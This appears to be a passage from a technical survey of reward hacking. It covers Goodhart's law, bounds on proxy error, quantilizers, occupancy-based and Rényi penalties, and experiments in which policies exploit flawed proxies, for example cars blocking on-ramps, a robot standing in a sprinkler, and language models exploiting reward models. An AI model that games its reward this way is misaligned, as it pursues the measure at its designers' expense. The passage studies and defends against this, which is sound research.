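Nobody can check a proxy reward in every state, so developers usually measure its average error on a data set. Suppose a proxy is right on 99.9 percent of the data and wrong by 1 on the rest, so its average error is 0.001. A policy that spends all its time in the states where the proxy is wrong visits them 1,000 times as often as they appear in the data, so the proxy's average error under that policy is 1. If the proxy overvalues those states, optimisation will lead the policy to them.

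Coverage measures this risk. Let C be the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often a policy visits them and how often they appear in the data. The policy's average error is at most C times the average error on the data. The argument for the uniform bound then gives

regret ≤ (C_best + C_chosen) × average error / (1 − γ)

where C_best is the ratio for the truly best policy and C_chosen the ratio for the chosen one. With an average error of 0.001 and γ = 0.99, two ratios of 10 give a bound of 2, the same as before. A ratio of 1,000 for the chosen policy gives a bound above 100, which is the whole scale. If the policy visits a state that never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite, and even a perfect score on the data guarantees nothing. A developer can estimate the ratio for the chosen policy, but not for the best one, because nobody knows which policy that is.

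In the comments on the blog post, John Wentworth argues that most real failures of proxies are of this kind. The number of dead snakes turned in for a bounty measures snake control well until people start farming snakes, and a count of nails measures a factory's output well until the factory switches to tiny, useless nails. In both cases, a roughly accurate proxy became completely wrong when the situation changed. A coauthor of the paper agrees that two rewards can look close on the states people usually see and still be far apart overall.

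### The angle between two rewards

A better measure of error would ignore harmless changes such as shaping and rescaling. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents each reward function as a vector with one entry per state and action, and removes the part that adds the same amount to every policy's return. The distance between two reward functions is then the angle between their remaining vectors. The two functions rank all policies identically at 0 degrees and in opposite orders at 180 degrees.

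In the workshop example, the true reward for a step of work is 1 in the workshop and 2 in the yard. Suppose the proxy reward is 1 in both places. Once we remove the part that affects all policies equally, the proxy gives ½ for working and −½ for moving. Its angle to the true reward is about 25 degrees.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a closely related distance, called a STARC metric. It scales both vectors to length 1 and takes half the distance between their tips, so it runs from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite ranking. An angle of 25 degrees gives a distance of 0.22. Earlier work by Skalse and others proved that this distance limits regret:

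regret ≤ U × (highest return − lowest return) × distance

where U is a constant that depends on the environment. The robot's best policy under the proxy is to stay in the workshop, which loses 8 on a scale from 0 to 18, or 44 percent. U must therefore be at least 2 here. There is also a lower bound of the same form, so if the distance is large, some change of policy looks like an improvement under the proxy but causes a correspondingly large loss. A small angle is thus both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, whereas a small uniform error is only sufficient.

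### Why the true return rises and then falls

Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski and colleagues study one form of it, in which optimising a proxy first raises the true return and then lowers it. They explain this using the geometry of occupancy measures.

The robot has three consistent policies, which are to stay in the workshop, to go to the yard and work there, and to shuttle back and forth without working. The occupancy measures of these policies are the corners of a triangle, and every other policy is a point on or inside it. Training on the proxy moves the robot's policy through the triangle, roughly in the direction that increases the proxy return fastest. If the robot starts by choosing actions at random, the path has two straight stretches.

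| Point on the path | Share of staying | Share of yard work | Share of shuttling | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 27.5% | 25% | 47.5% | 5 | 7.25 |
| Edge of the triangle | 50% | 50% | 0% | 9.5 | 14 |
| Best policy for the proxy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 | 10 |

On the first stretch the robot learns to stop shuttling, which raises the return under both rewards. By the time it reaches the edge, it no longer shuttles. The only way left to increase the proxy return is to skip the trip to the yard, since the proxy gives no reward for the step spent moving. Skipping the trip raises the proxy return by 0.5 and lowers the true return by 4.

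The same thing happens in larger problems, where the set of occupancy measures has many flat faces. If the angle between the rewards is less than 90 degrees and training starts away from the boundary, the first stretch always raises the true return. The path has to turn at each face, and after any turn the true return can start to fall if the angle between the rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face. For the robot, these angles are 25 and 4 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues prove that each stretch gains less proxy return per unit of movement than the one before, which is why the danger grows with further optimisation.

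One study tested how often optimizing a proxy reward first raises and then lowers the true return. It used grid worlds, cliffs, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. For each one, it blended a randomly drawn true reward with a second random reward in different proportions to make ten proxies. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 results. Because the rewards were randomly generated, we can't infer from this figure how often a carefully designed proxy would fail. Larger angles between the proxy and the true reward led to larger drops, but the angle explained only about 8 percent of the variation. The drops were also larger when the system gave more weight to the distant future, while the number of states made no significant difference.

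### Stopping before the fall

If we know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, we can tell when further training becomes risky. Let J₁ be the return under the proxy, u a policy's occupancy vector, and R₁ the proxy vector after removing the part that affects all policies equally. Karwowski and colleagues prove that some reward within θ of the proxy ranks the current policy above the next one exactly when

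(J₁(next) − J₁(current)) / ‖u_next − u_current‖ < sin θ × ‖R₁‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of change in behaviour. Their rule is to stop the first time this inequality holds. (The inequality is the wrong way round in the paper's pseudocode.) If the gain per unit never increases during training, the policy at that point has the best worst-case return on the path, among all rewards within θ that have the same length.

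For the robot, θ is 25 degrees and ‖R₁‖ is 1, so the threshold is 0.43. The first stretch gains 1 per unit of movement. The second gains only 0.07, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops training at the edge, with a true return of 14 instead of 10.

Stopping there would lose return under other rewards in the same range. If yard work were worth 0.8 per step, the robot would get a true return of 8.6 by stopping at the edge and 10 by continuing. The rule protects against every reward within the angle, so it gives up return whenever continuing would have been harmless under the true reward. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true return, but it lost an average of about 10 percent of the reward in random environments, 20 percent in trees, 30 percent in ordinary grids and 44 percent in grids with a cliff. Half the runs in random environments lost almost nothing, while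 a quarter of the cliff runs lost more than 70 percent. Some runs gained because they avoided a large fall.

A second method looks for the best worst-case policy among all policies, not just those on the training path. It maximises

J₁(policy) − tan θ × ‖R₁‖ × ‖u⊥‖

where u⊥ is the part of the occupancy vector at right angles to the proxy. The penalty is high for behaviour that the proxy doesn't reward but that another reward within θ might count heavily, for or against. In the example, the robot would go to the yard about half the time. A search for this policy can't get stuck, because every local maximum over the occupancy measures is also a global one.

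Both methods depend on θ. If the owner believed that the proxy was within 4 degrees of the true reward, the early-stopping rule would let the robot train until its true return had fallen to 10. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if θ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no rule. If θ is too large, the robot only stops too soon. They suggest estimating θ from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expert judgements of the true reward. They also outline a procedure that stops at the first risky point, asks for more information to reduce θ, and then continues. If θ eventually reaches zero, the procedure ends at the best policy under the true reward.

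One critic in the blog discussion expects the rule to stop training too early to be useful. In a Mario game with a reward for moving right, early training also makes the character more likely to fall into a pit. A rule that had to allow for a reward for falling into pits would stop training before the character learned to jump over them. Another commenter replies that a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward excludes rewards so opposed to the proxy. The objection still applies when the limit is loose. The rule also needs occupancy measures, which are hard to estimate in large environments. Language models trained on a learned reward can show a similar rise and fall in true reward, but another commenter warns that their training may be very unlike a direct path through the space of occupancies.

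### Proxies that never mislead

A stopping rule would be unnecessary if every improvement under the proxy were harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if a higher proxy return never means a lower true return. Formally, there must be no two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ is the return under one reward and J₂ the return under the other.

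Some simplified rewards pass this test. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks one set of rooms above another with a higher true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic fails, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has twice the true reward.

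In this example, the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system may also choose at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank them all equal. Suppose that in the workshop example, the proxy reward for yard work is 4/3 instead of 2. Staying, going to the yard and shuttling then have proxy returns of 10, 12 and 0, and true returns of 10, 18 and 0, so both rewards rank the three policies in the same order. But a robot that goes to the yard with probability 70 percent and otherwise shuttles has a proxy return of 8.4 and a true return of 12.6. The proxy therefore ranks this mixture below staying, even though its true return is higher.

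The proof relies on returns being linear in the occupancy measure. If two linear functions point in different directions, any region with room to move in every direction contains two points that they rank differently. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't remove this disagreement, since those regions also have room in every direction. But for any finite set of policies with different occupancies, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking nor gives all policies the same return.

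On its own, this theorem rules out only a guarantee that increasing proxy return never does any harm, so the harm could still be bounded. The proxy that gives a reward of 4/3 is hackable, yet its best policy, going to the yard, is also best under the true reward. A proxy that is within 0.01 of the true reward everywhere is usually hackable too, but at γ = 0.99 its best policy loses at most 2 in true return. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training is unlikely to find. Their example is a system that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They propose that a looser definition could ignore reversals smaller than some ε. Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation-based definition is also less strict, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*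 (2025) points out.

Because learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, Skalse and colleagues recommend using them to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting and validating the policy before release.

### Rewards that leave something out

A proxy that omits something people care about can cause much larger losses. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world with several attributes that a person values. More of each attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot keeps changing the world to increase a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

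One example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, it reaches the best possible state, 5 units of each attribute, for a total of 20. If it continues and no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1. The proxy increases throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

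Here the floor at zero limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy eventually leads to arbitrarily low true value under two conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad, which is typical when each attribute matters less the more of it there is. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, the result holds for every optimisation method and every choice of included attributes. The result doesn't hold if, for example, two attributes are equally valuable and always trade one for one, since shifting resources between them doesn't change the total value.

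The uniform-error bound gives no guarantee in this setting. The proxy's error grows as the omitted attribute falls, so if the attribute can fall without limit, no finite ε bounds the error in every state.

The theorem assumes that nobody intervenes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that guarantees are possible without this assumption. If the robot keeps all the omitted attributes constant, every gain under a suitably chosen proxy is a true gain. But the robot would have to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the proxy to include whatever matters most at the moment. This works if the robot changes the world slowly enough and reduces an omitted attribute only to increase an included one. Without the second condition, the robot could destroy large amounts of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch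 it off immediately. Combining the two approaches leads to the best possible state. The theorem therefore rules out optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy indefinitely under these conditions, but not optimising it for a limited time or under supervision.

### Wrong models of human behaviour

The results so far take the proxy's error as given. When a program learns the reward from demonstrations, much of the error may come from its model of the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate study how much the inferred reward can change if that model is slightly wrong. They call a model ε-robust to a particular mistake if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one, measured by the distance that runs from 0 to 1. They assume the program sees the demonstrator's entire policy, so more data cannot fix the errors they find.

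If people follow the softmax model but the program uses the wrong value of β, which describes how reliably they choose the best action, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. Brown and Niekum's loss bound is more sensitive to β because their method fixes the scale of the reward.

A tiny error in the model or in the estimate of the policy can also reverse the inferred reward. An owner who very slightly prefers the yard might choose it 50.1 percent of the time, while one who slightly prefers the workshop might choose the yard 49.9 percent of the time. They behave almost identically, but their rewards are opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this weakness, including the softmax model. Excluding very small rewards does not help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping. A nearly indifferent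 owner loses very little from the wrong choice, but the distance ignores scale and counts the reversal as the largest possible error.

Even a small error in the discount factor can cause a large error in how much a route is worth. Suppose a person can travel to a destination directly or by way of a café, and has a discount factor of γ = 0.9. We can add 90 to the reward for going to the café and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it one step later. At the person's own discount factor these changes cancel, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the person behaves the same way under both rewards. At γ = 0.95, the changes make going by way of the café worth 5 less, which can change the best route. Scaling up both changes makes this difference as large as we like, even if the two discount factors are almost equal.

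A program that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 infers the same reward in both cases. If the two possible true rewards are nearly 1 apart, the inferred reward must be at least about 0.5 from one of them. Skalse and Abate accordingly prove that the standard models are not ε-robust to any error in the discount factor for any ε below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The result requires only that actions have some effect on what happens next.

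They prove the same for errors about how the environment works. In one example, a person moves on a slippery grid, where stepping right takes them straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Stepping right is worth 1 on average under both, so the person's behaviour doesn't reveal which reward they have. If the grid isn't slippery, stepping right is worth 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

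These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible reward, but many of the problematic rewards are contrived. For example, few people value arriving at a café at 90 and leaving it at −100. If we know that the reward doesn't depend on where a slip ends, we can exclude the second reward in the grid example. Some experimental evidence is also encouraging. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve.

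Skalse and Abate also describe a high-probability version of their test. It starts with a set of likely rewards that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The program must choose a reward from this set whenever one fits the behaviour. If the model of the demonstrator is ε-robust on the set, then

P(distance between inferred and true reward ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.05 and an environment where U = 2, a policy that is optimal for the inferred reward would lose at most 10 percent of the range of returns with probability at least 95 percent. To use this guarantee, we would need a set of rewards broad enough to contain what people actually want but narrow enough to exclude pairs like the two in the café example. Skalse and Abate suggest simple rewards as one candidate, assuming that the true reward is probably simple.

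## Guarantees from staying close to a trusted policy

People often trust an existing policy without being able to write down everything that makes it good. If such a reference policy rarely does harm, a policy that behaves similarly can't do much more harm, whatever the proxy reward leaves out. The guarantees in this section make this idea precise and differ mainly in how they measure similarity.

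### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the simplest version, the quantilizer, in 2015. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), describes a system whose only task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks these actions by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

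Suppose traders choose among 1,000 plans with equal probability. The most profitable plan would crash the market at a cost of 5,000, which the proxy doesn't count, so the traders' expected hidden cost is 5. A system that maximises profit always picks this plan and incurs the full 5,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random among the 100 most profitable plans, so its expected hidden cost is 50.

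The general argument is equally short. A quantilizer picks any action at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability and c(a) the hidden cost, which is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·c(a) = (expected hidden cost under D) / q

Choosing q well requires an upper limit on the trusted distribution's expected hidden cost, but it doesn't require knowing which actions are costly. The table uses an assumed limit of 5 and assumed average profits for the trading example.

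| Share q | Average profit | Hidden cost at most | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 10 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 170 | 500 | −330 |

The best of these choices is q = 0.5. If the limit were 1 instead of 5, it would be q = 0.1.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that this guarantee is the best possible. If a strategy makes some action t times as likely as the trusted distribution does, all the hidden cost might lie in that action, in which case the strategy would multiply the expected cost by t. Among strategies that keep every such ratio at or below 1/q, the quantilizer earns the most proxy reward. Methods that maximise a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to the demonstrations often choose a single action, so they have no guarantee of this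 kind when the range of actions is continuous.

The factor of 1/q holds only if hidden benefits never offset hidden costs. Suppose the less profitable half of the plans each have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half each have a hidden cost of 20. The average hidden cost is still 5, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 now incurs 20 instead of at most 10. Carey proves a weaker bound for cases where hidden benefits have a known limit. If neither benefits nor costs have a limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If costs have a limit but benefits don't, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has a better guarantee than any quantilizer in between.

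In a task with many steps, the system has to quantilize over whole courses of action. If it picked from the top half separately at each of ten steps, it could make a disastrous sequence 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as under the trusted policy. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a version for environments where the system can stay in any state. The system wanders until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. The wandering itself has to be safe. If a faulty sensor inflates the reward of 5 of the 100 states above the threshold, the system has a 95 percent chance of ending up in a good one.

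Carey tested quantilizers on three games with poor proxies for the true reward. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded being far to the right instead of reaching the finish. In Hopper, it rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward instead of moving forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, while the true reward also penalised trapping the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the top share of human demonstrations, and in all three games they earned more true reward than systems trained to maximise the proxy.

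The comparison with plain imitation was less favourable. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, but those with larger q were not substantially better. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only game where the guarantee applied. The theorem assumes exact sampling from the top share, but the networks only approximated it. A small q also leaves them little data to learn from. For example, the top 1 percent of the 380 pinball demonstrations is about four.

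### Proxies correlated with the true reward

A quantilizer limits the largest ratio between new and trusted probabilities. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures the average ratio instead. Let μ be the new policy's occupancy measure and μ_ref the reference policy's, both scaled to sum to one. Then

χ² = Σ (μ − μ_ref)² / μ_ref = (average of μ/μ_ref under the new policy) − 1

χ² is zero if the two policies behave identically, and it is most sensitive to changes in rare behaviour. Raising the time a policy spends in some situation from 50 to 59 percent gives a χ² of about 0.03, while raising it from 1 to 10 percent gives about 0.82. A quantilizer has a χ² of 1/q − 1, which is 9 at q = 0.1.

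Laidlaw and colleagues combine this measure with their assumption that the proxy correlates with the true reward across the reference policy's behaviour. Let r be that correlation. For each reward, subtract its average under the reference policy and divide by its standard deviation there. In these units, let m be the new policy's average proxy reward. The improvement in average true reward over the reference policy is then at least

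(m − √(1 − r²)·√χ²) / r

The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching policies can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference policy times √χ². The remainder therefore accounts for at most √(1 − r²)·√χ² of the gain m, and the rest comes from the true reward.

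This leads to a training method called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO, which maximises

proxy return − λ·√χ²

The theory sets λ to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so the penalty is larger when the proxy is less reliable. Calculating occupancies exactly is infeasible in large problems, so ORPO trains a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, and uses its output to estimate the ratio μ/μ_ref.

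### Why penalise occupancies instead of actions

The usual penalty in language-model training compares the new and reference policies' action probabilities in each state, which can miss the cumulative effect of small changes. Suppose a robot can fall into a pit it can't escape. At each step outside the pit, its chance of falling in is 0.01 percent under the reference policy and 1 percent under the new one. The KL divergence is 0.036 per step. But at γ = 0.99, the new policy spends about 50 percent of its discounted time in the pit, compared with 1 percent for the reference policy, and the χ² divergence between their occupancy measures is about 24.5.

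Laidlaw and colleagues found the same problem in a simulator of diabetes treatment, where giving slightly less insulin at each step eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that none of a broad family of penalties on action probabilities, including KL and χ², can guarantee an improvement in true reward in every environment. The distinction disappears if a language model's task ends after one response, but it matters if the model holds a long conversation or uses tools.

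### The max-min version

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the set of all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. They look for the policy with the best worst-case return over this set. For any given policy, they derive a formula for the worst reward, so the program doesn't have to search for it. In the same units as before, the improvement in true reward is at least

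r·m − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − m²)

Here the true reward is r times the proxy plus a part uncorrelated with the proxy. Raising the average proxy reward by m adds r·m to the average true reward through the proxy part. This uses m² of the χ² divergence, so only the remaining χ² − m² can lower the uncorrelated part.

Suppose the reference policy receives proxy rewards of −1 and +1 equally often. A new policy takes only the actions that earn +1, in the same proportions as the reference policy. This gives m = 1 and χ² = 1, so the guaranteed improvement is r standard deviations, or 0.8 if r = 0.8. If the policy instead specialises in a fifth of those actions, its proxy reward is unchanged, so m is still 1. But χ² rises to 9 and the guarantee falls to 0.8 − 0.6 × √8 ≈ −0.9, so the true reward could be well below the reference policy's.

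The guarantee vanishes once χ² exceeds m²/(1 − r²). With m = 1, this limit is about 2.78 for r = 0.8 and 1.19 for r = 0.4. Since χ² is always at least m², when r = 0.4 a policy keeps the guarantee only if it achieves its proxy gain with almost the smallest possible change in behaviour.

ORPO's older bound reaches zero at the same limit, so the max-min bound doesn't guarantee an improvement for any additional policies. However, it is more accurate on both sides of the limit. For m = 1, χ² = 1.5 and r = 0.8, it guarantees an improvement of 0.38, compared with 0.33 from ORPO's bound. The two methods can therefore prefer different policies.

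Liu and colleagues also offer a linear version for cases where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Considering only rewards of this form makes the worst case less extreme. Solving the program also gives the weights of the worst-case reward, which can help a designer see which features a policy might be neglecting.

### Five tests of reward hacking

Both groups used the same five environments, most of which come from earlier research on reward hacking.

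- **Traffic:** A few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. With average speed as the proxy for short commutes, as in the earlier example, the cars learn to block the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway moves freely.
- **Pandemic:** The policy sets lockdown levels in a simulated population. The proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.
- **Glucose:** The policy gives insulin to a simulated patient. The true reward is the patient's health, while the proxy emphasises the cost of treatment.
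- **Tomatoes:** A robot waters plants in a small grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.
- **Language model:** A small reward model serves as the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs in the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

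| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancies | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

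In all five environments, optimising the proxy without a penalty was much worse than keeping the reference policy, and optimising it with the χ² penalty on occupancies was better. In traffic and glucose, the χ² penalty closed about 85 percent of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator it closed only 11 percent, because the reference policy was far from the best one. For the language model, its advantage over the KL penalty was small compared with the variation between runs.

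These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers selected using the true reward. A developer who doesn't know the true reward can't do that. The occupancy and χ² penalties also tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which helps. The language-model result has a further weakness, since the larger reward model is itself a proxy for human judgement. The researchers didn't train a policy on it directly because they found that a policy could exploit it too with enough optimisation.

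Liu and colleagues compared their methods with ORPO on the same tasks. The max-min policy had the best worst-case return, and its true return was competitive. Its worst-case advantage is partly by design, because the max-min method optimises that worst case and ORPO doesn't. In another test, they drew 1,000 random reward functions at each of several correlations, using features that the proxy lacked. The max-min policy had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations in both traffic and pandemic. The linear version did best at some correlations, but its worst-case return was worse when the true reward depended on features missing from its training. In the language-model test, an ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the reference policy.

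### Where the guarantee is weak

Nobody can calculate r without the true reward. Liu and colleagues trained policies with several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case return. They chose 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for tomatoes and the language model. This procedure doesn't estimate the actual correlation, because assuming a higher r improves the calculated worst case for any policy that raises the proxy reward.

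The guarantee depends heavily on the value chosen for r. Suppose a policy has m = 1 and χ² = 2.5. If r is 0.8, the bound guarantees a small improvement of 0.07 standard deviations. If r is really 0.4, the true reward could fall by 0.72 standard deviations. Developers could estimate r by asking people to score a random sample of the reference policy's behaviour. But with 100 scores and an observed correlation of 0.4, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.55. At m = 1, the largest χ² for which the bound rules out a loss would then be anywhere from 1.05 to 1.44.

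The guarantee also excludes any policy that does something the reference policy never does. Like the coverage ratio, χ² is infinite for such a policy, so in theory the penalty rules it out. In practice a discriminator only estimates χ², and Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's policies still entered situations the reference policy never reaches because the discriminator received too little training. More training greatly reduced the problem. They saw no such situations in the pandemic and glucose tests, but they suggest that the discriminator may have missed them. They left trajectories with these situations out of their worst-case scores and reported separately how often the situations occurred.

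For the same reason, these methods can't reach some good policies. They can't guarantee an improvement that requires trying something new. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the bound can be useless even without new situations. For every correlation between 0 and 1, they construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards while doing only things the reference policy does, yet the bound is never above zero for any policy. They support their claim that improvement is often possible with experiments, not a theorem.

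Finally, the guarantee is relative to the reference policy, so it is of little use if that policy is bad. If the reference policy is at most 0.5 standard deviations short of the best possible true reward and the guaranteed improvement is 0.38, the new policy is at most 0.12 short. If the reference policy is 10 standard deviations short, the new one may still be 9.62 short.

### When a KL penalty fails

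The KL penalty used in language-model training is also vulnerable to extreme errors in the reward. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

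Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. A new policy raises this probability to 10/t for one chosen value of t, but keeps the relative probabilities of outcomes above t the same, and likewise for those below t. Its average proxy reward is about 15 higher for any large t.

| Threshold t | Chance under the reference policy | Chance under the new policy | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
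|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

In the second row, the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but very occasionally produces a response with an enormous score. If such scores come from errors in the proxy, the average true reward is no higher than before. With a light tail, this strategy requires a larger KL divergence. If the chance of a score exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ, the same change would have a KL divergence of about 10 in both rows.

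The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models of 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for responses written by a language model looked light-tailed. Scores for random text were also mostly consistent with light tails, although one model's results were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found nothing that a policy could exploit in this way. Using the best example 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, for a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and other reward models may behave differently.

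Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty leads to ever higher true reward if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward is unbounded. But errors in real reward models probably aren't independent. In one of their counterexamples, the proxy is accurate for very good and very bad responses, and has large errors only for average ones. The errors are light-tailed and have mean zero at every quality level. Even so, the highest proxy scores go mostly to average responses, and selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields no benefit.

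Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail but can introduce a different error. For example, if a designer caps the profits and losses counted in a trading system's reward, a huge loss is penalized no more than a large one when both exceed the cap.

### How far χ² escapes the problem

In the table above, χ² rises as KL falls, so a limit on χ² would exclude these policies. Such a limit works because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average proxy reward can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations. This protection requires a finite standard deviation, which many but not all heavy-tailed distributions have. If the chance of exceeding t is 1/t^1.5, the standard deviation is infinite and the correlation r is undefined. A policy that raises this chance to 10/t has a χ² of 0.1 at t = 1 million and 0.01 at t = 100 million, so the χ² penalty fails just as KL does. A quantilizer needs only the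 average size of the error to be finite, because it can multiply that average by at most 1/q.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order that includes all three. At order 1 it is the KL divergence, and at order 2 it is log(1 + χ²). As the order goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, and a quantilizer limits that ratio to 1/q.

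The best policies under these limits weight high-scoring responses differently. With KL, a response's weight grows exponentially with its proxy reward. At order 2, responses below a cutoff get no weight, and above it the weight grows only in proportion to the distance from the cutoff. As the order goes to infinity, all responses above the cutoff get the same weight relative to the reference policy, as in a quantilizer.

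Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting a divergence of any order above 1 limits the gain in proxy reward, provided that the chance of the proxy reward exceeding t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, up to constants. This condition allows heavy tails with θ below 1, but not tails such as 1/t³, which the simpler argument from the standard deviation covers. Both results only bound the gain in proxy reward, and whether the true reward rises as well depends on how the proxy relates to it.

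Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a small reward model and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They created heavy tails by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which preserves the ranking of responses. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score first rose and then collapsed as training continued. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and then levelled off.

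The comparison favours the higher orders because all runs used the same penalty coefficient, and the Rényi divergence between two policies never falls as the order increases. The higher-order penalties were therefore at least as strong for any given change in behaviour, so some of their stability may come from a stronger penalty overall rather than better handling of extreme scores.

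## Uncertain reward models in language model training

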